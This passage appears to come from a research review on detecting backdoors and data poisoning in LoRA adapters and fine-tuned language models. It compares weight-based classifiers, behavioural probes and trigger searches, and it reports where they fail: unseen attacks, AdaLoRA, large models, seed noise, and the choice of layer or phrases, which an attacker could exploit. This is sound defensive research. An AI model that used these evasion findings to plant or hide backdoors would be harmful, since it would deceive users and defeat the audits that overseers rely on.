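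A neural network then classifies the stack. Its first layer is convolutional, as is common in image recognition, and treats the 64 matrices like the colour channels of a picture. This layer shrinks the matrices to a manageable size, and an ordinary multilayer network produces the classification from the result. All the adapters modify the same frozen base model, so a given entry has the same role in each, and the network can learn that particular regions of particular layers matter, even though neighbouring entries in a weight matrix are not related in the way neighbouring pixels are. This is the most flexible form of the trained combining rule, with about three million inputs for every adapter in the training set.

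To train and test PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues made PADBench, a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. It covers several base models, five kinds of adapter and five data sets: film reviews, news topics, question answering and two sets of general instructions. The team used four attacks on the film reviews and news topics. One inserts a rare word such as "cf", another inserts a fixed sentence, and the other two rewrite the text, one in a set grammatical pattern and one in a biblical style. Each attack poisons 5% of the training examples. The clean and poisoned training sets are random samples from the same source, so the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the task.

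The team trained a separate classifier for each combination, typically on 360 adapters, with 40 more for validation and about 100 for testing. On Llama-2 7B with LoRA, across eleven combinations of data set and attack, average accuracy over three training runs ranged from 98.3% to 100%, and the AUROC was never below 0.98. Results were similar for other base models, from RoBERTa-base to Llama-2 13B, and for an image classifier with a small white square as its trigger.

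On RoBERTa adapters that classify film reviews, PEFTGuard scored about 99%, while the best of four earlier detectors, MNTD, scored 88%. MNTD classifies a model's internal responses to a learned set of queries. On Llama-2 7B adapters for following instructions, it scored only 51%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because, of the two detectors that scored 50%, one was designed for an older type of network and the other relies on single-word triggers, whereas this attack inserts a whole sentence.

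PEFTGuard needs few training examples. With only 100 training adapters it reached 97% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.995, and with 200 it made no mistakes. It also made no mistakes when the adapters changed only the query, only the key or only the value matrices, so a backdoor can evidently leave a recognisable trace in any of the three. These results don't show which matrix carries most of the signal when an adapter changes several, because PEFTGuard scored perfectly on every version.

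The most informative variation replaces the convolutional layer with pooling, which shrinks a matrix block by block using a fixed rule. Average pooling, which keeps each block's mean, cut accuracy on news adapters from 98.3% to 50% and the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.742. Max pooling, which keeps each block's largest entry, gave 89.3% and 0.903. One would expect this if the trace consists of scattered extreme entries, which averaging dilutes but max pooling preserves. However, this kind of pooling normally works within each matrix, so the result is not evidence about averaging over layers.

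PADBench also contains backdoors that barely work. On one instruction data set, the attack success rate varies widely between adapters, but Sun and colleagues label all the poisoned ones "backdoored" because even a weak attack might produce harmful text. PEFTGuard nevertheless classified the adapters from this data set perfectly. It may be detecting weak backdoors that the behavioural test missed, or a side effect of training on poisoned data that would be present whether or not the attack succeeded.

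### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe each adapter with only 20 numbers. They compute five statistics for each of the query, key, value and output updates at layer 21: the largest singular value, norm, concentration, spectral entropy and kurtosis. Logistic regression turns the 20 numbers into a score. The team used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to fit the detector and set its threshold, then tested it on 50 of each. In the April version of the paper, the detector separates the two groups perfectly on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

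The strongest single feature differs between the three model families, so a feature that separates clean from backdoored Llama adapters may be a poor choice for Gemma. This is a reason to keep all 20 features rather than rely on a simple rule such as "high concentration means a backdoor".

The team looked only at layer 21, apparently because each adapter has weights at that layer alone. The February version states that all the adapters "target layer 21", and the April version contrasts "the finetuned layer" with "non-finetuned layers", though the wording is not conclusive. If so, the researchers already knew which layer to examine, and the detector did not have to find the backdoor among many layers. The worked example with 32 layers showed that this is a real advantage. Every direction needed for the ordinary task and the backdoor would also have had to fit into four matrices. Many adapters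 in real use are spread much more widely, like the one with 196 sites in Lelle's study.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose layer 21 after comparing several layers and ranks. They summarise the comparison in a "composite separability" score between 0 and 1:

| Layer | Rank | Composite separability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 27 | 16 | 0.74 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.61 |
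| 21 | 32 | 0.75 |

This score is an average of four quantities, rather than the detector's accuracy. Only one of them, the size of ΔW, comes from the weights. The other three come from activations: the AUROC and the accuracy of a probe (a small classifier trained on activations), and the symmetric KL divergence, which measures how far apart the clean and backdoored activations lie. Before averaging, the team rescales each quantity so that its lowest value in the comparison is 0 and its highest is 1. The 0.07 at layer 9 therefore means that layer 9 was near the bottom of the comparison on all four quantities, and it doesn't show that a detector would fail there.

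If each adapter has weights at only one layer, the comparison suggests only that an adapter trained at layer 21 is easier to recognise than one trained at layer 9. It cannot show where a backdoor would form if training could change every layer. An attacker can also choose where to put the adapter, and on these figures would avoid layer 21.

A further experiment tests whether the backdoor dominates the update. The researchers use only the direction u₁ of the output matrix's update at layer 21, and rank the words it makes more likely. They record the rank of the first word from the "HACK" family, the payload, or 21 if none is in the top 20. Clean adapters average 21.0. Backdoored adapters average 4.75 when 5% of the training examples are poisoned and 9.59 at 3%, so the payload is often easy to see. At 1% the average is 20.35, so the payload is nearly always missing from the top 20.

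The detector has a perfect score even though its benchmark includes adapters with 1% poisoning. For those adapters, it must rely on something other than a leading direction that reveals the payload. The backdoor might alter the 20 statistics through a weaker direction or another projection, or the backdoored adapters might differ from the clean ones for a reason unrelated to the payload.

### From 97% in February to 100% in April

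The February version added the four projections' updates, computed the five statistics once for the sum, and fed those five numbers to the logistic regression. Adding the matrices discards information, because opposite changes cancel and a strong direction in one projection can be obscured by the others. The sum of four rank-16 updates can also have a rank as high as 64.

| | February | April |
|---|---|---|
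| Base models | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama, Qwen and Gemma |
| Updates | Four projections added together | Four projections kept separate |
| Features | 5 | 20 |
| Clean test adapters classified correctly | 49 of 50 | All |
| Backdoored test adapters classified correctly | 48 of 50 | All |
| Effect of rank | 16 best, with 8 too weak and 32 too diffuse | Small compared with the effect of layer |

The two versions differ by only three adapters, which is too few to show that the separate projections caused the improvement. If the versions were equally good, all three errors would come from the February version about one time in eight. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reasonably expect a collapsed summary to be less robust across model families, but confirming this would require testing both summaries on the same adapters.

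The test sets are also too small to establish a low false positive rate. February's one false alarm among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9% at the 95% confidence level, and April's perfect score lowers that limit only to about 6%.

The simple-rule argument only partly explains the weights that the February classifier learned. Kurtosis had the largest weight, at 0.45, followed by concentration at 0.35. Spectral entropy, which should be low in backdoored adapters if the argument is right, had the smallest, at 0.04. Entropy and concentration largely measure the same thing, so the classifier may have used concentration in place of entropy. The large weight on kurtosis is harder to explain, because kurtosis responds to extreme entries in ΔW, and an update can have few directions without having extreme entries.

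The February version also includes a worked example of a backdoored adapter, but its numbers cannot all be right. The largest singular value is 8.5 and the concentration is 0.92, so the singular values must add up to 9.24. The example lists the norm as 12.3, but a matrix's norm cannot exceed the sum of its singular values. The example illustrates how the score works, but it isn't evidence of what a backdoored adapter looks like.

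### Recognising what an adapter was trained to do

The classifiers so far give a yes or no answer. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) asks whether the weights can also be used to identify what kind of training an adapter had. None of his adapters has a trigger, so they are not backdoored, but the study is useful here because he measures every layer and then checks the measurements against behaviour.

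Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, applied to the query and value matrices of all 28 layers. Ten are "healthy" adapters, trained on good responses to users. Most of the others were trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to teach a model to favour one over the other. Paul swapped the preferred and rejected responses, so eight adapters learned to prefer the more harmful response and six the less helpful one. He made ten more without training, by computing a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing less or flattering more and writing it directly into the LoRA matrices, a technique called steering.

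At each of the 56 sites, Paul computes the size of the update, the shape of its spectrum and its direction. The direction features are cosine similarities between the update's leading output directions and those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression on the features from all the sites separates healthy from altered adapters with an AUROC of 1.00. It also separates each pair of categories, including the two DPO groups. The direction features have weights about ten times those of the shape features and thirty times those of the size features.

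An earlier trial used three healthy adapters and four trained with DPO. After 600 steps of DPO, the norm, effective rank and stable rank were all within 4% of the healthy average when Paul summarised them over the whole adapter. A classifier that used each layer's features separately still identified every DPO adapter. The sample is small, but it gives an example of whole-adapter averages hiding a pattern that is present in the individual layers.

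The main experiment is also small. Paul reports that the query matrices do not distinguish the two DPO groups (AUROC 0.50), the value matrices distinguish them fairly well (0.83), and the two together distinguish them perfectly. He concludes that the query matrices show that something has changed and the value matrices show what. But the test set had only five adapters. If three came from one group and two from the other, there are six cross-group pairs to compare, and 0.83 means that one pair was in the wrong order. Random scoring would do at least that well 20% of the time and would be perfect 10% of the time.

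To test whether the weights predict harmful behaviour, Paul gave the adapters 330 harmful instructions and used a safety classifier to count how often they complied. Healthy adapters complied 11% of the time. Those trained to prefer harmful responses complied 27% of the time, and more often the longer they were trained. Adapters trained to be less helpful complied 15% of the time, a smaller increase over the healthy adapters than he had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

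Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the weight-based score and the compliance rate had a rank correlation of 0.72. Almost all healthy adapters scored near 0.001 and almost all DPO adapters near 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between the two groups and can't be used to estimate how harmful a particular adapter is. Among adapters trained to prefer harmful responses, the norm of ΔW had a correlation of about 0.99 with compliance. But the norm also rises with the number of training steps, so the training log alone would have been enough to make much the same prediction.

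A low score from the classifier trained on DPO adapters evidently means that an adapter is unlike the DPO adapters, not that it is safe. The classifier rated every steering adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter (an AUROC of 0.00), although all the steering adapters for reduced refusal were broken and produced incoherent text.

### Task, seed and recipe

The easiest test for a detector is to classify new adapters of the same kind as those it was trained on. A detector that fails this test is unlikely to work on any other kind. Passing it shows that the weights of adapters with and without the backdoor differ, but the backdoor is only one possible reason for the difference.

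Differences in the ordinary task the adapters were trained on can also mislead a classifier. If every clean adapter had learned from mathematics problems and every backdoored one from film reviews, a classifier could score 100% by detecting training on film reviews rather than the backdoor. Sun and colleagues avoid this by taking both groups' training data from the same source. The February version of the single-layer study names eight data sets used to train its clean adapters, ranging from mathematics to programming, but none for the backdoored ones. Paul's two DPO groups differ in their training text as well as their objective, because the data set has separate conversations for harmlessness and helpfulness.

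A classifier can also recognise an adapter by its random seed. The seed determines the initial random entries of A. Every input direction in ΔW = BA is a combination of A's rows, so if training changes A only slightly, two adapters with the same seed will respond to similar inputs even if they learned different tasks. Singular values contain little information about the seed, but the raw entries that PEFTGuard uses contain all of it. Paul trained his healthy adapters with various seeds and his main DPO adapters with a single seed, on 200 examples for each objective. The DPO adapters within a group differ mainly in how long they trained, so a random split puts near-copies of training adapters in the test set.

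Differences in training recipe can also confound these classifiers. Paul's healthy adapters come from supervised fine-tuning and his altered ones from DPO or steering, and he has no adapters trained with DPO on the correct preferences. His perfect separation of healthy from altered adapters could therefore reflect only the difference in training method. Poisoning can also change the recipe by accident. Adding poisoned examples to a data set, instead of altering existing ones, makes each pass through the data longer, and a longer run tends to enlarge the weight update.

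Researchers could remove most of these doubts by training adapters in matched sets of three, with the same data, seed and recipe. The first would be clean. The second would have the trigger and the payload in some of its training examples. The third would have the trigger in as many examples, but with correct answers. A detector that flags the third adapter as often as the second is responding to an unusual phrase in the training data, not to a backdoor.

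Even matched sets would not show whether a classifier recognises backdoors in general or just one backdoor. In PADBench, all the fixed-sentence attacks on film reviews use the same sentence and target answer, in both the training and test sets. When Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard only on news adapters with rare-word triggers, it scored 100% on new adapters of that kind and 50% on each of the other three attacks.

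## Tests on unseen attacks, models and sizes

PEFTGuard's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% on unfamiliar attacks, a kind of failure researchers had seen years before they began classifying adapters. A new attack, adapter type or base model can change what separates clean models from backdoored ones. Sometimes the detector's scores no longer rank backdoored models above clean ones. Sometimes they still do and only the threshold is wrong, which is easier to fix.

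### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

The earliest large tests took place in TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoors that began in 2020. IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, paid for the programme. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a series of competitive rounds. In a typical round, teams received labelled clean and backdoored models, built a detector and submitted it to a server, which ran it on models the teams had never seen. The report came out in January 2026, but the programme had ended before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Most of the results concern image models, small language models and agents trained in simulated environments.

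In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) entered one simple method in six competition rounds. They subtract the original pretrained model's weights from each suspect model's weights, then divide each tensor (a matrix or other block of weights) by its standard deviation. They pick the 1,000 most informative individual weights from the 25 tensors that best separate the labelled models, and a logistic regression turns these weights into a score. Each architecture needs its own classifier, usually trained on about 50 labelled models. The table gives the AUROC on the hidden test models.

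| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Simulated environment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Simulated environment | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In Round 13, the hidden test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. Only one entry scored above 0.8, and it worked by searching for the trigger. In the other five rounds, the teams could not see the test models either, but those models apparently came from much the same process as the training models, so a blind test does not necessarily use unfamiliar kinds of models.

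The method can still work when only the trigger is new. Huster and colleagues also trained 400 small classifiers of clothing images with two different triggers. A detector that had seen only one trigger reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 1.00 on the other when they first sorted the values within each tensor, but only 0.45 to 0.63 without sorting. Sorting helped because these classifiers had started from random weights, so units with the same function were in different positions in different models. Fine-tunes of one base model keep their units in place, so sorting mostly discards information, and on one set of image models it cut the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80.

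Subtracting the pretrained weights raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 in round 15 and from 0.90 to 0.96 in round 10, but made no useful difference in round 13. The gain probably comes from the rescaling that follows, because subtraction alone shifts every model by the same amount and so cannot make the groups easier for a linear classifier to separate. Subtracting first lets the method rescale each tensor by how much fine-tuning changed it, instead of letting the pretrained weights set the scale. A LoRA adapter already contains only the change, so its auditor gets this benefit without subtracting anything.

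Two further results from the programme concern how to combine layers. For one set of round 11 models, Huster and colleagues found that classifying models by the average norm of their weights was no better than guessing. When they gave a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) the norm of each tensor separately, it classified 64% of held-out models correctly. This detector was still weak, but it used information that averaging had discarded. A team from the research institute SRI treated the layers as an unordered set so that one detector could handle architectures it had never seen. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 over five rounds and was seldom among the best. Reese and colleagues suggest that ignoring the order of the layers may have been too strong an assumption.

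They found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models for which the teams had a reference set. In large, complex architectures, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant, and methods that search for the trigger worked better. Huster and colleagues saw a hint of this in question-answering models, where they detected backdoors less well in RoBERTa than in two less complex models. They suggest that a model with spare capacity can store a backdoor without disturbing its other weights much. Earlier researchers had found that in TrojAI's image models, the weights for the attacker's chosen class were shifted relative to those for other classes. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) found no such shift in backdoored code models. The paper attributes this to the models' greater size and to their triggers, such as lines of code that never run, which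 may need only tiny changes to the weights.

Adapters have since made detection easier in some respects. They restrict the change to a few directions per weight matrix, and they take so little compute to train that researchers can produce thousands with known labels. Z-PEFT, a detector by Pitzalis and colleagues, had an AUROC of 1.000 on Qwen1.5-7B and 0.998 on Llama-2 13B when tested on new adapters of the kinds it was trained on, so model size alone evidently does not prevent a classifier from detecting backdoors similar to those in its training data.

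### New attacks on a familiar base model

Z-PEFT takes 16 spectral features from every attention head in every layer and concatenates them as input to a logistic regression. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on news adapters with one attack at a time and tested it on all four attacks in PADBench. The table gives the AUROC, with the training attack on the left.

| Trained on | Fixed sentence | Rare word | Grammatical pattern | Biblical style |
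|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.999 | 0.829 | 0.917 | 0.882 |
| Rare word | 0.903 | 0.998 | 0.776 | 0.894 |
| Grammatical pattern | 0.880 | 0.601 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Biblical style | 0.952 | 0.872 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

Over the twelve pairs in which the training and test attacks differ, Z-PEFT averages 0.872 and PEFTGuard 0.815, with Z-PEFT scoring higher in eight. Detectors trained on one of the two attacks that rewrite the whole text do especially well on the other. A detector trained on fixed sentences also does well on grammatical patterns, and vice versa. Transfer can depend on which attack is used for training, however. A detector trained on grammatical patterns barely beats chance on rare words, while one trained on rare words scores 0.776 on grammatical patterns.

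Sun and colleagues reported 50% accuracy for PEFTGuard, but in the same kind of transfer, from rare words to the other three attacks, Pitzalis and colleagues measured an AUROC of about 0.80 to 0.85. The two teams trained their detectors separately, so the results are not exactly comparable, but it seems that PEFTGuard still ranked most pairs correctly and that much of the loss in accuracy came from the threshold. An auditor could adjust the threshold with some labelled examples of the new attack, but would have none if the attack were unknown.

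A real auditor would train on every attack available. In the next experiment, the detectors learned from three attacks together and faced the fourth.

| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Single-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Grammatical pattern | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |
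| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT does better when trained on three attacks than on one chosen at random (0.943 against 0.872). Training on three is no better than training on the best single attack for each target, which averages 0.945, but choosing that attack requires knowing the results. On grammatical patterns, training on three attacks did worse than training on biblical style alone, which gave 0.996.

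The comparison with PEFTGuard partly reflects how much computing each method needs. PEFTGuard reads the full matrices, and the 850 training adapters would have taken up about 3.3 tebibytes of memory. The team loaded them in parts and stopped training after 24 hours, when PEFTGuard had made nearly three passes through the training set. Z-PEFT finished in 31 minutes. The 0.840 is a fair estimate of what PEFTGuard achieves with that much computing, but longer training might have raised it.

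The single-layer detector in the table is the February version, which uses five numbers from layer 21. The April version needs all four attention projections, so it could not run unchanged on PADBench, which includes only query and value updates. Failure to transfer does not explain the low scores, because even when Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the same attack, it reached only 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for grammatical patterns and 0.64 for biblical style. PADBench adapters change every layer, and five numbers from one layer appear to contain too little information. This fits the suspicion that the detector's near-perfect results in its original study depended on adapters that had weights only at layer 21.

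Z-PEFT's accuracy in this experiment was between 89% and 97%, but the threshold again came from the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. This matters more here than in tests on familiar attacks, because much of the difficulty in detecting an unknown attack is finding a threshold.

The team also trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of data sets, attacks, ranks and adapter types. Its AUROC on held-out news attacks ranged from 0.878 to 0.998, but on Alpaca, one of PADBench's two backdoored instruction sets, it was only 0.635. The other set, Hard, was in the training mixture, and Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that the two attacks differ too much in style for one to substitute for the other. When the mixture included some Alpaca adapters, the detector perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters among the rest. The weights of clean and backdoored Alpaca adapters clearly differ,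 but the classifier had not learned from the other attacks which features to use.

### New ranks and adapter types

Z-PEFT still worked well on adapters of a rank missing from its training set. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on adapters with the Hard attack at every rank but one and tested it on the missing rank. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for ranks from 8 to 1,024 and 0.96 for rank 2,048. This is an easier test than a new attack because the attack stayed the same. For rank 256, the AUROC was 0.9999 when the training set contained only the Hard attack and 0.887 when it was the broad mixture. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but a more varied training set evidently does not guarantee better transfer.

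Detection also transferred well to most unseen adapter types. With one type held out at a time, the AUROC was at least 0.99 for ordinary LoRA, DoRA, LoRA+ (which trains A and B at different learning rates) and QLoRA (which compresses the frozen base model), but only 0.263 for AdaLoRA. AdaLoRA shifts rank between matrices during training, giving more to those that seem more important. This changes stable rank and entropy, two of Z-PEFT's main features, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

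An AUROC of 0.263 means that the clean adapter had the higher score in about 74% of pairs. Reversing the scores would give a passable detector, but an auditor would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know to reverse them. An auditor who had such adapters could retrain instead, and Z-PEFT separated AdaLoRA adapters perfectly when its training set included some.

### How the evidence is spread over the layers

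Pitzalis and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features behind it, to find out which inputs Z-PEFT relies on. In a logistic regression, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and a typical value. No layer, head or projection dominated consistently, though value projections had the largest overall share and several of the most influential features came from layers 20 and 26. The most influential combination of layer, projection, head and feature moved the score by less than about 0.17 in log-odds on average, and the top 10% of combinations accounted for only about 55% of the total influence.

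This might mean that each layer holds a small, separate part of the evidence, or that many layers hold the same evidence. The penalty on squared weights makes a logistic regression share weight among features that rise and fall together, even if any one of them would be enough. Retraining the detector without some of the layers would distinguish the two cases, since removing redundant layers should barely affect its performance.

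Pitzalis and colleagues argue that keeping heads and projections separate preserves signatures that broader summaries lose. Their results are consistent with this, but Z-PEFT and the single-layer detector differ in the number of layers, the projections and the features, as well as in how they treat heads. A fairer test would average the same features over all layers and feed the averages to the same classifier.

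### New base models and the choice of combining rule

For other base models, Z-PEFT trains and tests each detector on the same model. Lelle's single-author preprint of May 2026 instead computes the norm of ΔW at each site, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and combines the norms using the same fixed rules for several base models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Qwen 2.5 7B have 196 sites each, and Llama 3.2 1B has 112. The table gives the AUROC of four ways to combine the norms.

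| Combining rule | Qwen 1.5B (4 clean, 30 backdoored) | Qwen 7B (4 clean, 19 backdoored) | Llama 1B (3 clean, 3 backdoored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over all sites | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| Mean over all sites | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Mean over MLP sites | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Maximum | 0.892 | 0.566 | 0.778 |

The spread is perfect on the small Qwen model and close to useless on the small Llama one, where the mean is perfect. Lelle tentatively attributes this difference to how specific the triggers were. The Qwen adapters had learned to react to references to an RFC (a type of internet standards document), while the Llama adapters reacted to almost any prompt that began with "per". A narrow trigger might change a few matrices a lot, which raises the spread, and a broad one might change all of them a little, which raises the mean. The averages for individual projections don't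 fit this neatly, because the changes in the Llama adapters weren't uniform. The MLP's gate matrices grew by 4.1% and its down matrices shrank by 1.2%.

The groups are also too small to establish that the best rule changed. On Qwen 1.5B the mean put 2 of 120 pairs in the wrong order, so the spread's advantage there comes from those two. With three adapters in each Llama group, a useless feature would separate the two groups perfectly, in the expected direction, one time in 20, and Lelle tried 19 features. Choosing the mean at the outset would have worked almost as well on the first model and better on the other two.

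This spread also differs from the one in the worked example with 32 layers, because Lelle doesn't standardise each site first. In clean Qwen 1.5B adapters, the gate matrices already have the largest norms, on average over 50% larger than those of any attention projection. Poisoning also increases these norms the most, by 2.9% compared with 0.4% to 1.4% for attention, and increasing the largest values widens the spread. Increasing every norm by 3% would also widen it, so a clean adapter trained at a higher learning rate could trigger this detector. All the adapters in the study used the same learning rate.

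It is also unclear whether the spread detects working backdoors. Lelle trained some Qwen 1.5B adapters on too few poisoned examples for the attack to succeed. At two of these settings, the attack success rates were 0% and 1.7%, yet the spreads were 1.10 and 1.11 (in units of 10⁻⁴). Both are well above the highest clean value of 1.05, and above the average of about 1.08 for adapters whose backdoors worked much of the time. Longer training doesn't explain this, because every run had the same number of steps. The spread may be responding to an odd phrase or to contradictory labels in the training data, which an auditor might want to know about even if there is no working backdoor.

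On Qwen 7B, poisoning raised the spread by less than the ordinary variation between clean adapters. On the 1.5B model, the increase averaged 4.2 times the standard deviation of the clean adapters. On the 7B model it was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, because the increase itself was almost nine times smaller and the clean adapters varied roughly twice as much. Each standard deviation comes from just four clean adapters, so these ratios are rough.

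Most of the variation came from the random seed, which set the adapter's initial weights, the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples. Here are the spreads for the three seeds that Lelle used for both clean and backdoored 7B adapters, in units of 10⁻⁵:

| Seed | Lowest spread | Highest spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.73 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.14 | 6.38 |
| 42 | 6.23 | 6.42 |

Each range includes a clean adapter and several backdoored ones. The values vary more with the seed than with the backdoor. Even the AUROC of 0.645 may overstate detection performance, because seed 42 gives the highest values and was used for 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters but only one of the four clean ones.

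Testing more clean adapters would give a better estimate of this variation but would not reduce it. Lelle suggests comparing each suspect with a clean baseline that covers several seeds. Subtracting a single baseline number from every adapter's spread would not change the adapters' order, so the AUROC would stay the same. Standardising each of the 196 sites before combining them might help if the seed and the backdoor affect different sites.

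Lelle's 7B result seems to confirm TrojAI's finding that backdoors are harder to detect in large models, but Z-PEFT was nearly perfect on familiar adapters for two other 7B models. The studies used different attacks, tasks and detectors, so model size is not the only difference. Z-PEFT learned from hundreds of labelled adapters which features indicate a backdoor, while Lelle reduced each adapter to one number by a fixed rule. The 7B failure is good evidence against using such a number, but the weights may still contain traces of the backdoor. The evidence for Z-PEFT is also incomplete, because PADBench includes no MLP matrices, where Lelle found the most growth.

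Each rank needed its own threshold. On Qwen 1.5B, the spread separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly at ranks 8, 16 and 32, although there were only three adapters of each kind at ranks 8 and 32. But the threshold from rank 16 flagged none of the six adapters at rank 8 and all six at rank 32, because the spread rises with rank. Lelle's formula leaves out the constant α/r that scales an adapter's update. Including it would not have helped, since α was 16 throughout and the correction would have made the rank-8 values the largest. An auditor can usually read an adapter's rank from a file that comes with it, but has to train clean adapters at that rank to set the threshold.

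### A detector that runs the model

Lelle also built a detector that runs the model, and its threshold did transfer. It puts each of about 20 short phrases in front of real injection attempts and records how often the adapter labels them BENIGN. The score is the highest rate for any phrase minus the average across all phrases. A clean adapter should score near zero, while a backdoored one should score higher if any phrase resembles its trigger.

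The highest score among four clean Qwen 1.5B adapters set the threshold at 0.025. Without adjustment, the same threshold correctly classified all seven Qwen 7B adapters and all four Llama 1B adapters that Lelle tested.

| Base model | Clean adapter | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.016 | 0.382 to 0.847 (six adapters) |
| Llama 1B | 0.012 | 0.168 to 0.603 (three adapters) |

The transfer is easy partly because the score is a difference between two shares of answers, which means the same thing in every model, whereas a norm depends on the rank, the seed and the base model.

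Each new base model had only one clean adapter in this test, and one correct verdict is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 95%. In a later experiment on Qwen 1.5B, Lelle ran a larger set of phrases on another clean adapter. It scored 0.031, which would have been a false alarm at the original threshold. The paper acknowledges that testing more clean adapters would probably raise the threshold. The backdoored adapters in the table score far higher, so this would hardly affect their detection.

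The choice of phrases is a more serious limitation. For the 7B test, Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list but kept five other references to RFCs, and the adapters had learned to react to nearly any of those. The Llama adapters were just as easy to detect by accident, because many of the phrases began with "per". One nonsense phrase, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", set off two of the Llama backdoors at least 85% of the time. An auditor who had no idea what the trigger looked like might choose phrases that don't set off the backdoor.

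Without any RFC phrases, the detector still caught 25 of the 30 backdoored Qwen 1.5B adapters. It did much worse against a second trigger, a longer phrase made mostly of common words. When none of the test phrases resembled this trigger, three backdoored adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one scored 0.029. The average rate over all phrases separated the backdoored adapters from the clean one slightly better, at 0.008 to 0.019 against 0.004.

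Published detectors that run the model can also fail on a new task. STRIP, originally a method for image classifiers, mixes each input with unrelated material and treats unusually steady answers as a sign of a backdoor. Among six of Lelle's adapters, the clean ones kept answering INJECTION whatever text was added, while the backdoored ones gave varying answers. STRIP therefore ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one, for an AUROC of 0. Its scores were informative but reversed, as Z-PEFT's were on AdaLoRA.

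An auditor can cover some of these gaps by using both kinds of detector. On Qwen 1.5B, the spread of norms caught all six adapters that at least one of the two behavioural scores missed when tested without RFC phrases. On Qwen 7B, the spread is too noisy to be a useful backup, so an auditor who guesses the wrong kind of phrase is likely to miss the backdoor.

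## Finding a trigger with only clean models for comparison

Classifiers such as PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT learn from hundreds of labelled adapters and can fail on attacks missing from that collection. An auditor with no backdoored examples can still train ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model and look for differences between them and the suspect model. In a single-author preprint from November 2026, Khilar uses such a comparison to find a word of the trigger, which is harder than deciding whether a backdoor exists.

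### Earlier searches of the embedding table

The obvious place to look for a trigger word is the embedding table, which holds the vector that each token starts with before the first layer. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, compared this table in fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early language model, with the original. They argue that fine-tuning moves a word's embedding by an amount that grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A trigger word is rare in ordinary text but common in the poisoned data, so it should move much further than its ordinary frequency would predict. Their score is

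‖δ‖ / log max(f, 20)

where δ is the change in the word's embedding and f is the word's frequency in ordinary text. The 20 keeps the denominator from shrinking towards zero for very rare words. In a model that classified film reviews, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and other words scored below 0.1. The team wanted to remove backdoors, not name their triggers, so they simply reset the 200 highest-scoring words to their original embeddings.

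This search finds nothing in a typical LoRA adapter, which leaves the embeddings unchanged. It can also fail when the embeddings do change. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ranked 72,558 tokens by how far their embeddings had moved in five fully fine-tuned models with backdoors. The trigger's rank ranged from 40th to 8,106th. They did not divide by word frequency, so this does not directly test the 2022 score.

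Khilar freezes the embedding table in every model, so any trace of the trigger has to be in the transformer layers.

### Measuring the update's response to each token

Khilar's models are trained on questions about 171 capital cities. In one eighth of the examples, the trigger appears with an answer that agrees with the user. The training data also contains decoys. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", they include "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which always appear with honest answers.

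The first step is to subtract a clean fine-tune's update from the suspect's:

D = ΔW_suspect − ΔW_clean

Both models started from the same base, so D is also the difference between their weights, and some of what they both learned cancels out.

The second step is to work out what each layer normally receives when the model reads a given token. At layer 0 (Khilar counts from zero) this depends directly on the token's embedding, but each later layer receives a vector that the layers before it have altered. Khilar therefore runs the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year" and "She explained that", each followed by the token k, and averages the vectors that enter the layer's matrices:

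x(k) = (x₁(k) + x₂(k) + x₃(k) + x₄(k) + x₅(k)) / 5

For a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, this takes about 246,000 short runs, or less than fifteen minutes on one GPU. The auditor can reuse the results for every suspect and never has to run the suspect itself.

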